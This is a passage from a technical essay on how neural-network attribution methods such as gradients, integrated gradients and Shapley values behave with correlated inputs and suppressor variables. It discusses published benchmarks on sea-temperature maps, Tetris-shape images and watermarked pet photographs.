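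Whether to count the movement through x₂ depends on why the inputs are correlated. If x₁ causes x₂, changing x₁ will also change x₂, and the mean gradient for x₁ misses part of its causal effect. If x₂ causes x₁, or something else causes both, changing x₁ won't change x₂. A slope of 1.35 would then overstate the effect of changing x₁, and the gradient would be the better estimate. The correlation is 0.9 in all three situations, so scores that include the covariance can't show which one applies either. Sarpong and Commey note more generally that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that these assumptions are seldom stated and hold even less often.

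### Two forecasts that agree on every real case

A paper from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), turns the problem of unconstrained directions into a test. The task is to forecast the next value in a series from the two before it, x₁ and then x₂. The paper compares three forecasting functions, in which β, γ and δ are non-zero constants:

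- f₁ = βx₂
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For the comparison between f₁ and f₂, x₂ equals δx₁ plus random noise, and x₁ affects f₂ but has no effect on f₁ once x₂ is known. For the comparison between f₁ and f₃, x₂ is exactly δx₁, with no noise. The bracket in f₃ is then always zero, so f₁ and f₃ give the same forecast for every input that can occur. But the derivative with respect to x₁ is −γδ for f₃ and 0 for f₁.

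The paper holds that x₁ should score zero for f₁ and f₃ and above zero for f₂. The scores for x₁ were:

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient saliency, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| integrated gradients, and a version for time series | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

All four gradient methods gave both f₂ and f₃ different scores from f₁. The first row follows from the formulas. If the constants were the same throughout, γ and δ must both have had an absolute value of 0.5, because the derivative with respect to x₁ is γ for f₂ and −γδ for f₃.

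Integrated gradients can give arbitrary scores even when its path passes only through realistic points. Here, the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to a real case stays on x₂ = δx₁, but the method still divides the change in output by coordinate axis. It gives −γδx₁ to the first input and (β + γ)x₂ to the second. The arbitrary terms in γ cancel in the total but remain in the separate scores.

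FIT, WinIT and Dynamask replace an input with values chosen to suit the rest of the series. They gave f₁ and f₃ the same score, as the paper requires. But FIT and WinIT gave x₁ a score of zero for f₂, and Dynamask gave it a very low one, although x₁ affects f₂. The paper describes these methods as the most promising starting point, but on this evidence they avoid false positives mainly by scoring almost everything near zero.

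The paper's standard for a correct answer is also open to question. It requires the same scores for functions that agree on all real cases, and a score of zero for any input that makes no difference once the others are known. When x₂ is exactly δx₁, neither input makes a difference once the other is known, so both should score zero, even though the forecast changes from case to case. The paper gives the credit to x₂ because it comes later and passes on the influence of x₁. That may be a sensible account of how the series arose, but it can't be inferred from the forecasts, since βx₂ and βδx₁ are equal in every real case.

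## Can an input unrelated to the target deserve a high score?

The matching thermometers got arbitrary scores because the data only partly determined the function. A score can also look wrong when the data fully determine the function. Some inputs are unrelated to the target, yet the most accurate possible network has to give them weight.

Statisticians call an input a suppressor if it is unrelated to the target but helps prediction by removing noise from another input. For example, if one microphone records a speaker in a noisy room and another records only the noise, subtracting the second recording from the first leaves clean speech, even though the second contains no speech.

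### Subtracting the noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, reduced the problem to two inputs. The target z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, η is noise that has nothing to do with z, and

x₁ = z + η,  x₂ = η.

The difference x₁ − x₂ equals z, so it predicts the target perfectly. If η is also 1 or −1, decided by a fair coin, there are four equally likely cases:

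| Target z | Noise η | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Knowing only x₂ is no better than guessing, since each of its values occurs once with each target. Knowing only x₁ determines the target when x₁ is 2 or −2 but not when it is 0, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Knowing both inputs raises it to 100%.

An MLP can compute the difference with two hidden units, as y = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₂ − x₁). Its gradient is (1, −1) in all four cases, its connection-weight scores are 2 and −2, and both versions of Garson's score give each input 50%. All these measures rate the input that is useless alone as just as important as the one that carries the signal.

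Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model would correct each reading for the patient's age, and age would then be a suppressor.

### The best weights when the noise is partly shared

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out a more realistic version in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI means "explainable AI"). The first input is still the target plus noise and the second is pure noise, but the two noises are correlated rather than identical. They follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c.

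The best classifier follows in two steps. The best estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is x₂ times the covariance of the two noises divided by the variance of x₂:

(c·s₁·s₂ / s₂²) · x₂ = (c·s₁/s₂) · x₂.

Subtracting this estimate from x₁ leaves

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂) · x₂ = z + remaining noise,

where the remaining noise has variance s₁²(1 − c²) and is independent of x₂. There is nothing more to gain from x₂, so the best classifier predicts 1 when this difference is positive and −1 when it is negative. Its weights are therefore proportional to 1 and −c·s₁/s₂. Wilming and colleagues get the same answer from the general formula for two normal classes with equal covariance,

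w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise and μ₁ = (1, 0) and μ₂ = (−1, 0) are the class means. They then rescale the weights so that their squares add up to 1.

For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 for x₁ and −0.71 for x₂, so the unrelated input, x₂, has a slightly larger weight in magnitude. It deserves that weight because adding it to x₁ raises the best accuracy from 87% to 97%, which removes about three quarters of the errors.

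The log-odds of class 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other class's) are 6.9·(x₁ − 1.01x₂). The probability is the sigmoid of this, so the x₁ and x₂ components of its gradient are in the ratio 1 to −1.01 at every point. If an MLP estimates the probability accurately, its gradient must come close to that ratio wherever there are enough data. Retraining from new random weights won't change it much, and more data will only make the weight on x₂ more certain.

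The suppressor ranks high partly because of the inputs' units. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input, √1.8 for x₁ and √0.5 for x₂, gives 0.94 and −0.50. Wilming and colleagues also mention a case where the suppressor's weight is twice the other, with variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8. Standardising also reverses that ranking, giving 0.62 for x₁ and 0.35 for the suppressor. In this two-input model, standardising always ranks the suppressor lower, because the ratio of its standardised weight to that of x₁ is |c|·s₁/√(1 + s₁²) in size, which is below 1.

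This doesn't carry over to larger problems. Suppose ten sensors all read z + η and an eleventh reads η. If the network splits the weight evenly among the ten, each of them has a weight of 0.1 and the eleventh has −1. With noise of variance 1, the standardised weights are 0.14 and −1, so the suppressor ranks far above every input that carries the signal.

### Which other methods credit the suppressor?

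Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for many popular methods on this classifier. Most gave x₂ a non-zero score whenever c was not zero:

- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, recovers the classifier's own weights, up to a constant.
- Integrated gradients and the standard forms of LRP also reduce to the weights, multiplied in some cases by the input.
- Permutation importance shuffles one input among the cases and measures how much the error grows. With the numbers above, the mean squared error rises by 1.91 for x₁ and 0.51 for x₂.
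- A counterfactual explanation looks for the nearest input that would change the decision, and it always involves moving x₂.

The methods that gave x₂ a score of zero measure how the prediction varies across real cases. When x₂ is one unit higher, x₁ is on average 1.01 units higher, and the two effects on the output cancel (0.70·1.01 − 0.71 = 0). The average prediction is therefore the same at every value of x₂. M-plots draw this average as a curve, so they are flat for x₂. The pattern, the covariance of each input with the output, is also zero for x₂.

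Shapley values, which come from game theory, can support either answer. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each input by the average change it makes to the prediction. This requires predictions from only some of the inputs, and the missing ones are commonly filled in in one of two ways. The interventional version draws them from the whole dataset, ignoring the known inputs, while the observational version draws them from cases that match the known inputs.

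The observational version takes account of the correlation but does not solve the problem. For the case (2, 0), the interventional version gives x₁ the whole output of 1.41, because x₂ is at its average. The observational version gives x₁ 1.18 and x₂ 0.23. This is sensible because an x₁ reading of 2 usually includes about one unit of noise, and x₂ would then usually be above zero. Finding x₂ at zero suggests that the noise is small, which makes class 1 more likely.

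Shapley values can also divide the variance that a model explains among its inputs. Wilming and colleagues found that x₂ then gets a value of zero if the calculation keeps the full model's weights for every subset of inputs, but a nonzero value if it fits a new model to each subset.

### The case against crediting it

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues propose a rule that most of these methods break. Under their "statistical association property", a method may give an input a non-zero score only if the input is statistically related to the target. They consider this property necessary for the main purposes people have in mind, but do not claim that satisfying it makes a score correct.

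One use of importance scores is to check a model against expert knowledge. A radiologist who sees a high score for tissue unrelated to cancer may reject a model that was properly using that tissue to remove noise from the rest of the image. Scores are also used for scientific discovery, and researchers could pursue a gene with no link to the disease because it scored highly as a suppressor. People also use scores to decide what to change, but changing a suppressor doesn't affect the real outcome. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to apply such recommendations to the target itself.

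They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In another example, X₁ = Y − X₂, and the model recovers the target Y exactly as x₁ + x₂. The output is then independent of X₂, and they write that intervening on X₂ would not affect the output.

The answer depends on how X₂ is changed. Suppose Y = 5 and X₂ = 2, so X₁ = 3 and the output is 5. Raising the real quantity X₂ to 3 lowers X₁ to 2, and the output stays at 5. Changing only the program's input x₂ from 2 to 3 leaves x₁ at 3, and the output rises to 6.

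### The case for crediting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a real-world quantity from the number given to a program to represent it. Those numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relations between the quantities themselves. We can therefore use interventional Shapley values to answer a question about the program without knowing the causes outside it.

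Their main example is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and they are always equal. For the case (1, 1), the observational version gives x₂ a score of ¼, while the interventional version gives it 0. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a model that computes x₁ − x₂ would describe a different program if it left out x₂.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which the interventional scores came closer to the true attributions. This adds little to their argument because they defined the true attribution as the weight times the input's distance from its mean, which is what the interventional version computes for a linear model.

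Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue for gradients. They call a score qualitatively faithful if its sign shows whether slightly raising the input raises or lowers the output, and quantitatively faithful if the changes in output are proportional to the scores. For differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, they prove that any method with guarantees as strong as the gradient's must give scores with the same signs as the gradient. A quantitatively faithful method must either be equivalent to the gradient or rest on a worse approximation of the classifier.

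The proofs show that the gradient is the best measure of sensitivity, but they can't establish that a radiologist or a geneticist is asking about sensitivity.

### Can one score satisfy both sides?

Janzing and colleagues want inputs that the model ignores to score zero, and Haufe and colleagues want the same for inputs unrelated to the target. A score can do both. For example, multiplying each weight by the input's pattern gives zero to an ignored copy, because its weight is zero, and to a suppressor, because its pattern is zero.

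The statistical association property conflicts with another requirement that many attribution researchers accept: if two cases differ in only one input and get different predictions, that input must have a non-zero score. In the classifier above, (0, 0) and (0, 1) differ only in x₂ and get different predictions, so x₂ must have a non-zero score. The statistical association property requires its score to be zero, so no method can satisfy both requirements here. Potyka and colleagues' strict form of faithfulness also requires a non-zero score for x₂, because it allows a zero only where the output doesn't respond to the input at all.

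Both sides can therefore be right about the numbers, so the remaining question is whether being unrelated to the target makes an input unimportant.

### Unrelated until x₁ is known

In the table of four cases, x₂ by itself carries no information about the target. But in the two cases where x₁ is 0, x₂ determines the target, which equals −x₂.

The same happens with normally distributed noise. When x₁ is 0.5, the probability of class 1 is 97% if x₂ is 0 but only 3% if x₂ is 1, because x₁ then probably consists of a negative signal and a lot of noise. So x₂ is independent of the target on its own but strongly related to it once x₁ is known. The weight on x₂ reflects this real relation in the data, not an error of the model or a quirk of the scoring method.

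The statistical association property counts only each input's individual relation to the target. This is a problem for the two coin tosses from the first section, because the property would require a score of zero for each, even though they predict the target when both are known.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept this objection, even though Haufe is among the property's main defenders. Their example is a target equal to the product of two independent inputs. They code the inputs as 0 and 1, which makes each input related to the target, but the example works with −1 and 1. They conclude that scoring an input requires considering it jointly with the others, but that doing so from data alone brings back the suppressor problem.

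They illustrate it with a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. A reading of 130 after 20 grams of carbohydrate means diabetes with a probability of 99%. After 80 grams, the probability is about 1%, because breakfast explains the reading. Observational Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as lowering the probability of diabetes. That is correct as a statement about evidence, but a reader could easily take it as a reason to eat a bigger breakfast.

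Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes that are otherwise unrelated. Knowing the glucose level makes those causes, breakfast and diabetes, informative about each other. Martin and Haufe avoid this effect by measuring how informative an input would be if someone had set the other inputs instead of observing them. An artificially set glucose level would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a score of zero. Glucose still gets credit for being more informative when the breakfast is known.

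The two coins keep their credit under this rule because each toss is a cause of the target. In effect, Martin and Haufe replace a statistical condition with a causal one. This fits intuition better, but it requires a diagram of what causes what, which researchers seldom have. Their method also requires fitting two models for every input and every subset of the others, which is practical only for a handful of inputs.

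### Which definition does each use need?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between the two versions of Shapley values depends on what the score is for. That seems right, but two options are too few. For the classifier with the 0.70 and −0.71 weights, at least five reasonable questions about x₂ have different answers:

| Question about x₂ | Sense of importance | Answer |
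|---|---|---|
| What happens if its sensor breaks and sends unrelated noise? | sensitivity | accuracy falls from 97% to 81% |
| Is it worth collecting? | predictive value | yes, the best accuracy without it is 87% |
| Does it differ between the classes? | association alone | no |
| Does it help to interpret x₁? | association given x₁ | yes, a great deal |
| Would changing it change the class? | causal effect | no |

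**Debugging a model** usually calls for a sensitivity measure. If the x₂ sensor breaks, the network does worse than one trained without x₂, and an engineer who had seen a score of zero for x₂ would not expect this.

However, sensitivity alone can't show whether the network has learned something bad. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of watermark in photographs of cats and dogs. If most of the dog photographs have a watermark, the network can use it as a shortcut, which will fail on photographs without it. If the watermark is equally common in both classes, it may act as a suppressor, whose effect the network should remove. An engineer should break the network's dependence on the watermark only in the first case, but the score can be non-zero in both.

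Audits for discrimination have the same difficulty. Suppose that ability is unrelated to sex, but interviewers give every man one point too many. The best prediction of ability subtracts that point for men, so sex has a large gradient even though the predictions are unrelated to sex. An auditor who saw the gradient and removed sex from the inputs would restore the men's advantage. The gradient does show that a man and a woman with equal interview scores get different predictions, which an auditor may also want to know.

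The opposite error is possible too. Potyka and colleagues describe a lender's model that gives low scores to members of an ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. An explanation that follows the correlations in the data could attribute those scores to income and make a biased model look fair. On the other hand, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* shows that an observational score can credit an input that the model never received. In a model of five-year mortality, the score credited body mass index, which the researchers had left out, because the other inputs were correlated with it. Such a score could help reveal that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its makers deliberately excluded.

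Critics of gradients have a stronger case when the goal is scientific discovery, because a high score should then mean that the input is related to the target in the world. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue, who needs to know where a function originates. A large weight on a region that only records shared noise would dangerously mislead the surgeon. The same weight is no problem in a brain–computer interface that helps a paralysed patient communicate, because it makes the decoding more accurate.

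An input's score can also mislead when the input is related to the target. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but its observational Shapley values suggest that it lowers the risk, because a high index is an explanation for high blood sugar other than diabetes.

Still, insisting that an input be associated with the target on its own gives up much of the reason for training a network. Testing each input against the target separately doesn't require an MLP, and it would miss both coins. It is better to compare models that predict the target from the inputs with models that predict the inputs from the target, as *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) recommends. An input like x₂ matters only in the first kind of model, which marks it as a possible suppressor. One of the coins would show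 the same pattern, so the comparison identifies inputs to investigate but doesn't settle what they are.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tested how well Shapley values identify the genes behind a drug response. It used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and an artificial response equal to the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. With a lasso model, observational Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did. But the noise was in the response, not the genes, so no gene was needed to cancel noise in another. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of sharing credit among correlated genes but provides little evidence about suppressors. Interventional scores gave similar results when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes. This approach took seconds, compared with six hours for the observational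 calculation.

**Advice to a person** depends on whether the person wants to change the model's prediction or the real outcome. The same paper trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to the average value, one after another. Following the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk much more than following the observational ones. This is useful to an applicant who wants the bank's model to predict a lower risk. The experiment measured only the model's predictions, so it does not show that the applicant would be more likely to repay.

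A suppressor's gradient can be badly misleading when used for advice about the real outcome. In the blood pressure example, a model that corrects for age predicts a lower risk for the older of two patients with the same reading, but growing older does not protect against the disease.

The statistical association property would rule out that mistake, but it isn't enough to make advice safe. Asthma meets this requirement in the pneumonia data because it was associated with survival, and acting on that association could have killed patients.

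The property is also not always necessary, although Haufe and colleagues maintain that it is. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 40% to 20% for severely ill patients and from 10% to 5% for the rest. If two thirds of the treated patients are severely ill, but only one sixth of the untreated, then 15% of each group will die. The drug is unrelated to death overall, so under the property its score must be zero. A network that also takes severity of illness as an input would have a negative gradient for the drug, which in this case correctly reflects the drug's benefit. The drug and the suppressor look alike in the data, since each is related to the target only when another input is known. A doctor needs to know what causes what to tell which one is worth changing.

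## How large is the effect in trained networks?

Measuring how much correlated inputs distort importance scores is hard with real data, because the correct scores are unknown. The rankings from the Granada bus survey changed from network to network, but the survey had noisy answers as well as correlated questions. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation deliberately. They trained 360 MLPs on artificial maps of sea temperature and built the target so that they knew every input's true contribution.

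### A target made of separate parts

The design comes from Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*. They divided the oceans into 458 grid cells and generated a million maps of temperature anomalies (differences from the seasonal norm), with the same correlations between cells as in real monthly records. The target is a sum of one function per cell:

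y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + …

Each Cᵢ is a chain of straight segments with random slopes, and it equals zero when the anomaly is zero. The cells don't interact, so cell i's contribution relative to a zero anomaly is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained an MLP with six hidden layers of ReLU units on 900,000 of the maps. It explained just over 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, compared with 65% for a linear regression. For each test map, they then calculated the correlation across cells between the scores and the true contributions:

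| Score | Average correlation with the true contributions |
|---|---|
| gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| gradient times input, integrated gradients, setting one cell to zero | about 0.8 |
| gradient times input, for the linear regression | about 0.55 |

The plain gradient scores poorly because it measures sensitivity, while the test compares it with contributions. A cell with a slope of 2 contributes 3 when its anomaly is 1.5 and −3 when its anomaly is −1.5, but its gradient is 2 both times. Anomalies are negative as often as positive, so the sign of a slope doesn't determine the sign of the contribution. If all the inputs were positive and about the same size, the contributions would be nearly proportional to the slopes and the gradient would score well. A fairer test would compare the gradient with the true slopes, which are also known.

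When a function is a sum of separate parts, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each cell exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), and so does setting the cell to zero and measuring the change in output. Both methods would therefore reach a correlation of 1 on the true function. They reached only 0.8 on the network, so the network must have learned a noticeably different function, even though it explains 99% of the variance. This is possible because some combinations of correlated cells hardly vary, so an error in the network's response to them barely affects its predictions.

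### Nine levels of correlation

Krell and colleagues used the same kind of target and network with 460 cells. They strengthened the real correlations in nine steps by mixing in a larger share each time of a matrix in which every correlation is 1. By their formula, two cells that were originally uncorrelated have correlations of 0.10, 0.28, 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.94, 0.98, 0.996 and 0.9996 at the nine steps.

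At each level they generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps. They trained ten networks on each set, varying only the random starting weights. They then explained every network's predictions for 100 unseen maps, mainly using gradient times input and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling.

With 1,000 training maps, the average agreement with the true contributions did not fall as the correlation rose. At first it increased, which Krell and colleagues attribute to the maps becoming simpler and the task easier. But the spread widened, sharply so at the sixth level, where even the originally unrelated cells have a correlation of 0.94. The scores were often closer to the truth than before, but more were also far from it. Larger training sets reduced the problem, and with a million maps the agreement was strong at every level. SHAP gave much the same results.

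Someone who has one network and wants to explain one prediction could not see this risk from an average. The result for a million maps is also less reassuring than it looks, because collecting that many monthly maps would take 83,000 years. The smallest training set, with 1,000 maps, is the most realistic, and even that would take 83 years to collect. The targets also contain no noise, so real measurements could require still more data for the same precision.

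Differences between correlation levels may not be due to correlation alone, because each level has its own randomly generated target function and the networks predict better when the correlation is stronger. The spread at each level reflects differences between maps as well as between networks. Krell and colleagues acknowledge that some poor scores may come from maps for which the network's prediction was poor.

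### Did the networks differ, or did the scores misread them?

Correlation could widen the spread in two ways. It could lead the networks to learn different functions, since redundant inputs allow many solutions, or it could make the scores worse at describing whatever the networks had learned. Krell and colleagues tried to tell these apart with two measures of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores match the network's own behaviour:

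- The first sets 50 random cells to zero and records the change in output. After 30 repetitions, it correlates these changes with the sums of the scores of the replaced cells.
- The second changes one cell at a time to five typical values, and correlates the average change in output with the size of the cell's score.

As the correlation increased, both measures rose slightly and then hardly changed. Krell and colleagues conclude that the scores still described the networks correctly and that the networks had learned different functions.

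The example of the two matching thermometers shows why this inference is reasonable. Suppose one network computes 3x₁ and another computes 10x₁ − 7x₂. When both thermometers read 1, gradient times input gives (3, 0) for the first network and (10, −7) for the second. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the outputs by 3 and 10, which are exactly the scores for x₁. Both sets of scores are perfectly faithful to their networks, but they differ, so at most one can match the true contributions.

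Critics object that the scores assume some cells can change while the others stay fixed, and the measures make the same assumption. At the highest level of correlation, nearly every cell in a map has about the same anomaly, so a map with 50 cells set to zero is unlike anything in the training data. The measures show that the scores predict how the network would respond to such a map, but not whether that response is relevant to real maps.

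The evidence would also be stronger if it showed that the particular maps with poor agreement had normal faithfulness. Still, I think the conclusion is probably right for this benchmark. The earlier figure of 0.8 supports it in a different way, since integrated gradients would have been exact if the network had learned the true function.

### Checking the networks against each other

For each map, Krell and colleagues compared how well the ten networks' scores agreed with each other and how well they agreed with the true contributions. The relation was roughly linear, with scores closer to the truth when the networks agreed more. Since the true contributions are unknown in practice but networks can be retrained, Krell and colleagues suggest using disagreement between retrained networks as a warning that correlated inputs are affecting the scores.

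The correlation between two networks' scores can be used to infer how well each network's scores correlate with the true contributions if the scores equal the true contributions plus errors that are unrelated to the truth and to each other. For example, if each network's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true contributions, the correlation between the two networks' scores will be 0.8² = 0.64. A researcher who sees 0.64 could then infer 0.8.

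The inference fails if the networks share an error. For example, weight decay makes networks split the weight evenly between two matching thermometers, even when only one belongs in the true function. Disagreement between networks is therefore good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right. Krell and colleagues also say the relation needs testing on other data and other kinds of network.

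### Larger patches of sea

If the networks differ mainly in how they divide credit among neighbouring cells, summing the scores in each neighbourhood should remove much of the disagreement. Krell and colleagues tested this with SHAP on four of the ten networks, using square patches (superpixels) of up to 8 × 8 cells. Agreement with the truth rose substantially, and much of the improvement was already present at 2 × 2. The improvement tended to be larger for the more strongly correlated datasets.

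Some of this gain would occur even without any shift of credit between neighbours. Suppose four neighbouring cells have the same true contribution and their scores have independent errors. Adding the four scores would raise their correlation with the true contribution from 0.8 to 0.94, because the errors partly cancel. Comparing the patches with groups of four distant cells would help show how much of the gain is specific to neighbours.

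Krell and colleagues calculated the patch scores both by applying SHAP to whole patches and by adding up the SHAP scores of single cells. The results were almost identical, which they take as further evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate. But the two methods must agree for any function that is a sum of separate terms, one per cell, however correlated the cells are. The agreement mainly shows that the networks had learned few interactions between cells, as they should have with this target. In earlier work on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell's team found that scores for different groupings could lead to opposite conclusions about the model.

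### A network with 14,075 genes

The scores in the sea-temperature experiment also spread over more cells as the correlation rose, even with large training sets. Eastman and Pande (2019) found thinly spread scores in a real application in *Predicting Gene Expression Between Species with Neural Networks*. They trained an MLP with one hidden layer to predict the activity of 20,352 genes in human liver cells from that of 14,075 genes in rat liver cells treated with the same compound. For compounds not used in training, the predicted and measured values had a correlation of 0.70.

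For each human gene, the rat gene with the largest absolute gradient scored on average only about twice as high as the 50th. They had hoped that each human gene would depend on a few rat genes, mainly its counterpart in the rat. The activity of different genes is so highly correlated that about 1,000 well-chosen genes are enough to predict the other 21,000 or so in the human genome. They suggest that, because of this correlation, the network averages over many genes to reduce noise.

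This is plausible, but they did not test it, and other causes are possible. They trained with dropout, which randomly switches off half the units at each step and so discourages reliance on any one of them. They also had only 1,024 training pairs, which can vary in at most 1,024 of the 14,075 possible directions. The data do not constrain the gradient in the remaining 93%.

A ratio of two is also not far from what chance would produce. Among 14,075 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero, the largest in absolute value is typically about 1.4 times the 50th. The flat ranking might therefore reflect averaging over related genes, leftover randomness from training, or both. Retraining the network would help to distinguish these explanations, because genes that ranked highest by chance would seldom do so again.

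### A distractor in the corner

Other experiments test the effect of suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 × 8 pixels from three components:

image = signal pattern × class + distractor pattern × random number + correlated noise.

The class is 1 or −1. The signal pattern occupies the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor pattern occupies the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor for the upper left.

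They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. One was a neural network with no hidden layer, whose gradient equals its weights. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the gradient still assigned considerable importance to the upper right corner. Permutation importance and LRP gave that corner much higher scores than the lower left, which contains the signal without the distractor.

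Wilming and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the class-related pixels above the others. Among the methods for neural networks, the gradient came third on single images, ahead of LRP and behind two methods that used the covariances in the training data. When they removed the signal from the lower left corner, so that every useful pixel contained the distractor, the methods affected by suppressors made more false identifications.

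The benchmark confirms that the suppressor problem appears in trained classifiers and can be large. Its size depends on how strong the distractor is and where it overlaps the signal, both of which the researchers chose. They don't claim that their numbers apply elsewhere. The classifiers also had no hidden layers, so the results are weak evidence of how an MLP would handle a non-linear problem.

### Shapes on noisy backgrounds

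Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the test to non-linear problems and included an MLP among the models. Their images contain shapes from the game Tetris, and in the simplest problem the classifier has to distinguish a T in one corner from an L in another. A description of the benchmark by Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, lists four versions of the task:

- adding the shape to the background
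- multiplying the background by a function of the shape
- adding the shape at a random position and angle
- adding both shapes, with the class depending on whether they have the same sign

Each version comes with three kinds of background: white noise, in which every pixel is independent; correlated noise, which is white noise smoothed so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other; and real photographs. The researchers count only the pixels of the shapes as important. One of their measures is the share of the top-scoring pixels that belong to a shape, where the number of top-scoring pixels equals the number of pixels in the shapes.

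In most cases the methods scored lower with correlated noise than with white noise. They often did little or no better than random scores, and some did worse than an edge-detection filter. Models with equal accuracy could also produce quite different explanations.

A perfectly trained network would score lower with correlated noise. If a pixel inside a shape and its neighbour just outside have equally strong noise, the formula for suppressors gives their best weights in the ratio 1 to −c, where c is the correlation between the two noises. With white noise, c is 0 and the neighbour gets no weight. If smoothing raises c to 0.9, the neighbour's best weight is −0.9 times the inside pixel's, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

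Smoothing also leaves so little fine detail in the background that the training data barely constrain how the network responds to such detail. Some of the weight outside the shapes may therefore be left over from the random start, as in the sea-temperature networks. The drop in performance doesn't distinguish these leftover weights from suppressor weights. Retraining from new random starts would, because only suppressor weights should return each time.

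The version with two shapes also conflicts with the linear benchmark's definition of importance. In one class, both shapes are brighter than the background or both are darker, while in the other, one is brighter and one is darker. Each pixel is therefore bright equally often in both classes and has no relation to the class by itself. Such a pixel is unimportant under the linear benchmark's definition but important under that of XAI-TRIS, so the two benchmarks score methods by different criteria. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a correction for suppressors and tests it on these images.

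### Watermarks that catch the eye

The success of edge detectors suggests that some scores may follow what stands out in an image, whether or not it is informative. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested this on 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks in three settings:

- the watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- it appeared on half of each
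- it never appeared

Networks from the first setting used the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. In every setting, pixels in the watermarked area scored about twice the image average when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in this ratio. Whether the network was trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained no more than 3%.

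The formulas may be part of the reason. Methods that multiply a gradient by the value of the input give results that depend on how the input is coded, as the two classifiers of handwritten digits showed. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the networks were about as accurate as before. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings for one form of LRP and a method related to integrated gradients, and in two of the three for integrated gradients itself.

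The size of these scores is a poor way to detect a shortcut. Clark and colleagues also argue that the scores depend very little on what the network has learned, but that is harder to establish from this experiment. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may still use those pixels as suppressors, and a network trained without watermarks has had no chance to learn to ignore them. The AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had one, so their predictions did respond to it somewhat. The researchers also used absolute values, which discard any difference in direction between the settings.

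All the networks were convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and the five methods did not include the plain gradient. For MLPs, the result is mainly a reason to be cautious about gradient times input and related methods, which can rank an input highly just because its value is far from zero.

### Would a better network help?

If a network had learned the best possible function in the sea-temperature benchmark, integrated gradients would match the true contributions exactly. The wide spread that Krell and colleagues found therefore comes mostly from the functions the networks actually learned, and more data can reduce it. The thin spread of scores in the gene network may have the same source, but one trained network isn't enough to tell.

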